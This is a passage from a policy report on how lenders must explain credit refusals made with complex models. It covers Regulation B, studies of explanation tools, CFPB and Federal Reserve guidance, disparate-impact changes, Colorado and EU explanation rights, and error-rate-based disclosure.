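When the first applicant is compared with all applicants, the missing credit line is a second, minor reason for the refusal. The notice could describe this reason simply as "home-equity credit line", but an applicant with a clean record and a credit line would get the same wording because they have one. If the first applicant responded by opening a credit line, the score would rise only to 0.6, and the credit line would later prevent approval even after the past default had dropped off the record.

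The commentary accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either listed method. It doesn't explain how to judge similarity for a model that has no separate score for each factor.

### How well commercial tools find the reasons

FinRegLab and the Stanford researchers Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested whether explanation tools could meet these requirements. Their study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022, updated 2023), covered tools from seven companies and open-source methods such as SHAP and LIME, applied to credit models ranging from simple regressions to neural networks.

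For refusals, the researchers checked whether the inputs each tool identified were related to the model's prediction and whether different tools identified the same inputs. Some tools reliably found relevant inputs, even for complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best for every purpose. Two tools could also identify different inputs for the same refusal without either being wrong, because credit files contain many correlated inputs that carry similar information.

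The study also examined gaps between groups. Removing the inputs that a tool associated with a gap was a poor remedy and could make predictions much less accurate. Automated searches for alternative models did better, often finding models with smaller gaps and only modestly lower accuracy. An explanation could therefore help to locate a gap without showing how to fix it.

Lenders still have to test the tool they choose on their own model. CFPB examiners found that auto lenders had not validated their methods for selecting reasons. The examiners also noted, according to Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month*, that the law has no exception for advanced technology.

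### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

In May 2022 the CFPB told lenders that their duty to give reasons for refusing credit covers black-box models. *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that lenders had to give precise reasons even if their model was too complex for them to identify those reasons. Circular 2023-03 added that a reason chosen from the CFPB's sample form was enough only if it was specific and was a principal reason for the refusal.

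The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, including a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring and promotion. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final.

The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give reasons. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes circulars as policy statements that impose no legal requirements on lenders. ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary still require accurate reasons, whatever kind of model the lender uses. Enforcement may have changed more, since the Bureau announced in the same notice that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still act.

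Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03, on complex algorithms, on 5 May 2026. This may be a mistake for Circular 2022-03, which covered the same subject and made the same points. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page showed no such circular in early December 2026, but this is weak evidence because the page also omitted a major rule that the CFPB issued in April. Until someone finds the CFPB's own copy, lenders should treat the 2026 circular as unconfirmed and rely on the regulation and commentary.

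### Disparities between groups after April 2026

The April 2026 rule left the duty to give reasons unchanged but removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Under the effects test in the old commentary, a lending practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means.

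Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test. The consumer advocacy group NCLC quotes the new commentary in its analysis, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A facially neutral input now matters only if it is a proxy that someone designed or applied to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people by a protected trait.

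The CFPB's reading of ECOA greatly limits what a regulator can do with a targeted explanation. In the credit test by Blattner and colleagues, the regulator could nearly close the approval gap without asking whether the lender had intended it. A CFPB examiner could still discover that credit card limits account for much of a gap, but this would not show a violation without evidence of intent. A regression looks the same whether the lender chose card limits to exclude minority applicants or because they predict default, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the lender's internal documents.

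The Bureau had already stopped looking for disparate impact. Its *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* for 2024 states that the agency had closed the parts of examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact and terminated orders based on it. The Bureau now concentrates on direct evidence of intentional racial discrimination with identified victims. The new rule also gives lenders less reason to look for models that produce smaller disparities, a task for which FinRegLab found automated tools useful.

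Other laws still give regulators and plaintiffs a reason to look for disparities. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and home-equity credit lines. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cites state laws in New York and Illinois that courts and agencies have read as allowing such claims. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule. Private plaintiffs can also argue that the CFPB has misread ECOA, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation.

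The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) seeks to overturn the rule. The plaintiffs include SolasAI, one of the companies whose tools FinRegLab tested.

PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records used in lending can act as proxies for unfair practices. A regulator could use the conditional averaging described earlier to look for such proxies, but would still have to decide which law a given result might violate.

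### Access to the data in Colorado

Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. Banks must also show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and provide a way to correct errors. The state has since adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

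Full data and a short list of reasons help with different problems. An applicant who sees all 500 inputs can spot a missed payment that was recorded by mistake, even if it would not have made the top four reasons. But the full data don't show which inputs mattered, so an applicant whose data are all correct learns little about why the bank refused the application.

### Approving models inside banks

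SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), concerns the approval of whole models. The first overseer is the bank's own validation team, and the provider is the team or vendor that built the model. The guidance recognises that their incentives may conflict and recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed.

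Validators usually examine a model's theory and assumptions to assess whether its design is sound. For some models, the guidance suggests that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical. It doesn't specify which measures to use, how faithful they should be or which population to test them on. A validator could therefore report a surrogate's average fidelity without checking how well it fits particular groups.

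The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened and monitoring its performance as products, customers and markets change. These checks can reveal that a model has stopped working even when nobody can explain why. They also help a bank that buys a model from a vendor and never sees its code.

SR 26-2 replaces guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of a model leads to a legal violation or an unsafe practice.

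The SR 26-2 guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for them. A bank that used a language model to assess loan applications would therefore have no specific guidance from SR 26-2 on validating the model's explanations, but it would still have to give refused applicants accurate reasons under Regulation B.

### Rights to an explanation in the EU

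The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and she wanted to know how the check had used her data.

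The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation.

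The judgment leaves the company much choice over which changes to report, and Bordt and colleagues' argument suggests that it will choose those that are hardest to challenge. Under the judgment, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must still give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The authority or court may be better able than the customer to check the information.

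Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations make using an AI system's output. The right covers most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. It applies if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right can apply even when a human makes the final decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide it.

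A rejected job applicant could therefore learn that an AI ranked the candidates and that a manager interviewed only the top ten. Article 86 does not specify an explanation method or a standard of fidelity, so it is unclear whether the employer would also have to explain what determined the ranking.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Because Article 86 depends on the Act's high-risk category, anyone who wants to rely on it should check the amended text for its current start date.

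### Error rates as a trigger for disclosure

Rights like these depend on a person asking about one decision. Cofone and Strandburg instead propose requiring more disclosure when a system's results look suspicious. They treat companies and public agencies that use decision-making algorithms as agents of the public, and they don't think regulators should accept trade secrecy claims without examining them. They start with an error profile, which shows how a system's mistakes are distributed across groups.

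The two-input lender shows how this could work. Suppose its scores are exactly right, so that 70% of applicants who score 0.7 would repay, and that it approves only applicants who score at least 0.75. A regulator could compare applicants with and without a credit line.

| Type of error | No credit line | Credit line |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good borrowers refused | 38% | 100% |
| Share of bad borrowers approved | 29% | 0% |

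The lender refuses every good borrower who has a credit line, which a list of average effects would not reveal. If people with credit lines were a protected group, the lender would have to justify this pattern or disclose more.

The lender could reasonably answer that its scores are accurate and that it applies the same cut-off to everyone. Error rates can show that a group is faring badly, but not which inputs are responsible. The regulator would need an explanation that includes the interaction between the two inputs to understand why the cut-off excludes every applicant with a credit line. She could then decide whether 0.75 is acceptable.

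Error rates don't depend on an explanation method, so a regulator can use them for any system whose decisions she can compare with outcomes. Cofone and Strandburg apply their framework to generative and agentic AI as well as to scoring models. But a real lender doesn't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, so to fill in the table it would have to estimate those outcomes or approve a random sample of applicants below the cut-off. Error rates from normal times are also little help in predicting how a system will perform in a recession, so a regulator worried about one would still need an explanation.

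Cofone and Strandburg also propose that companies disclose different information to different audiences. Applicants, the public and competitors want different information and could misuse it in different ways. A lender might publish its error rates and the general characteristics of its training data, but give more sensitive details only to a regulator. A company can disclose what data it used, what outcome it trained the model to predict and where it set the cut-off, even if nobody can fully interpret the model.
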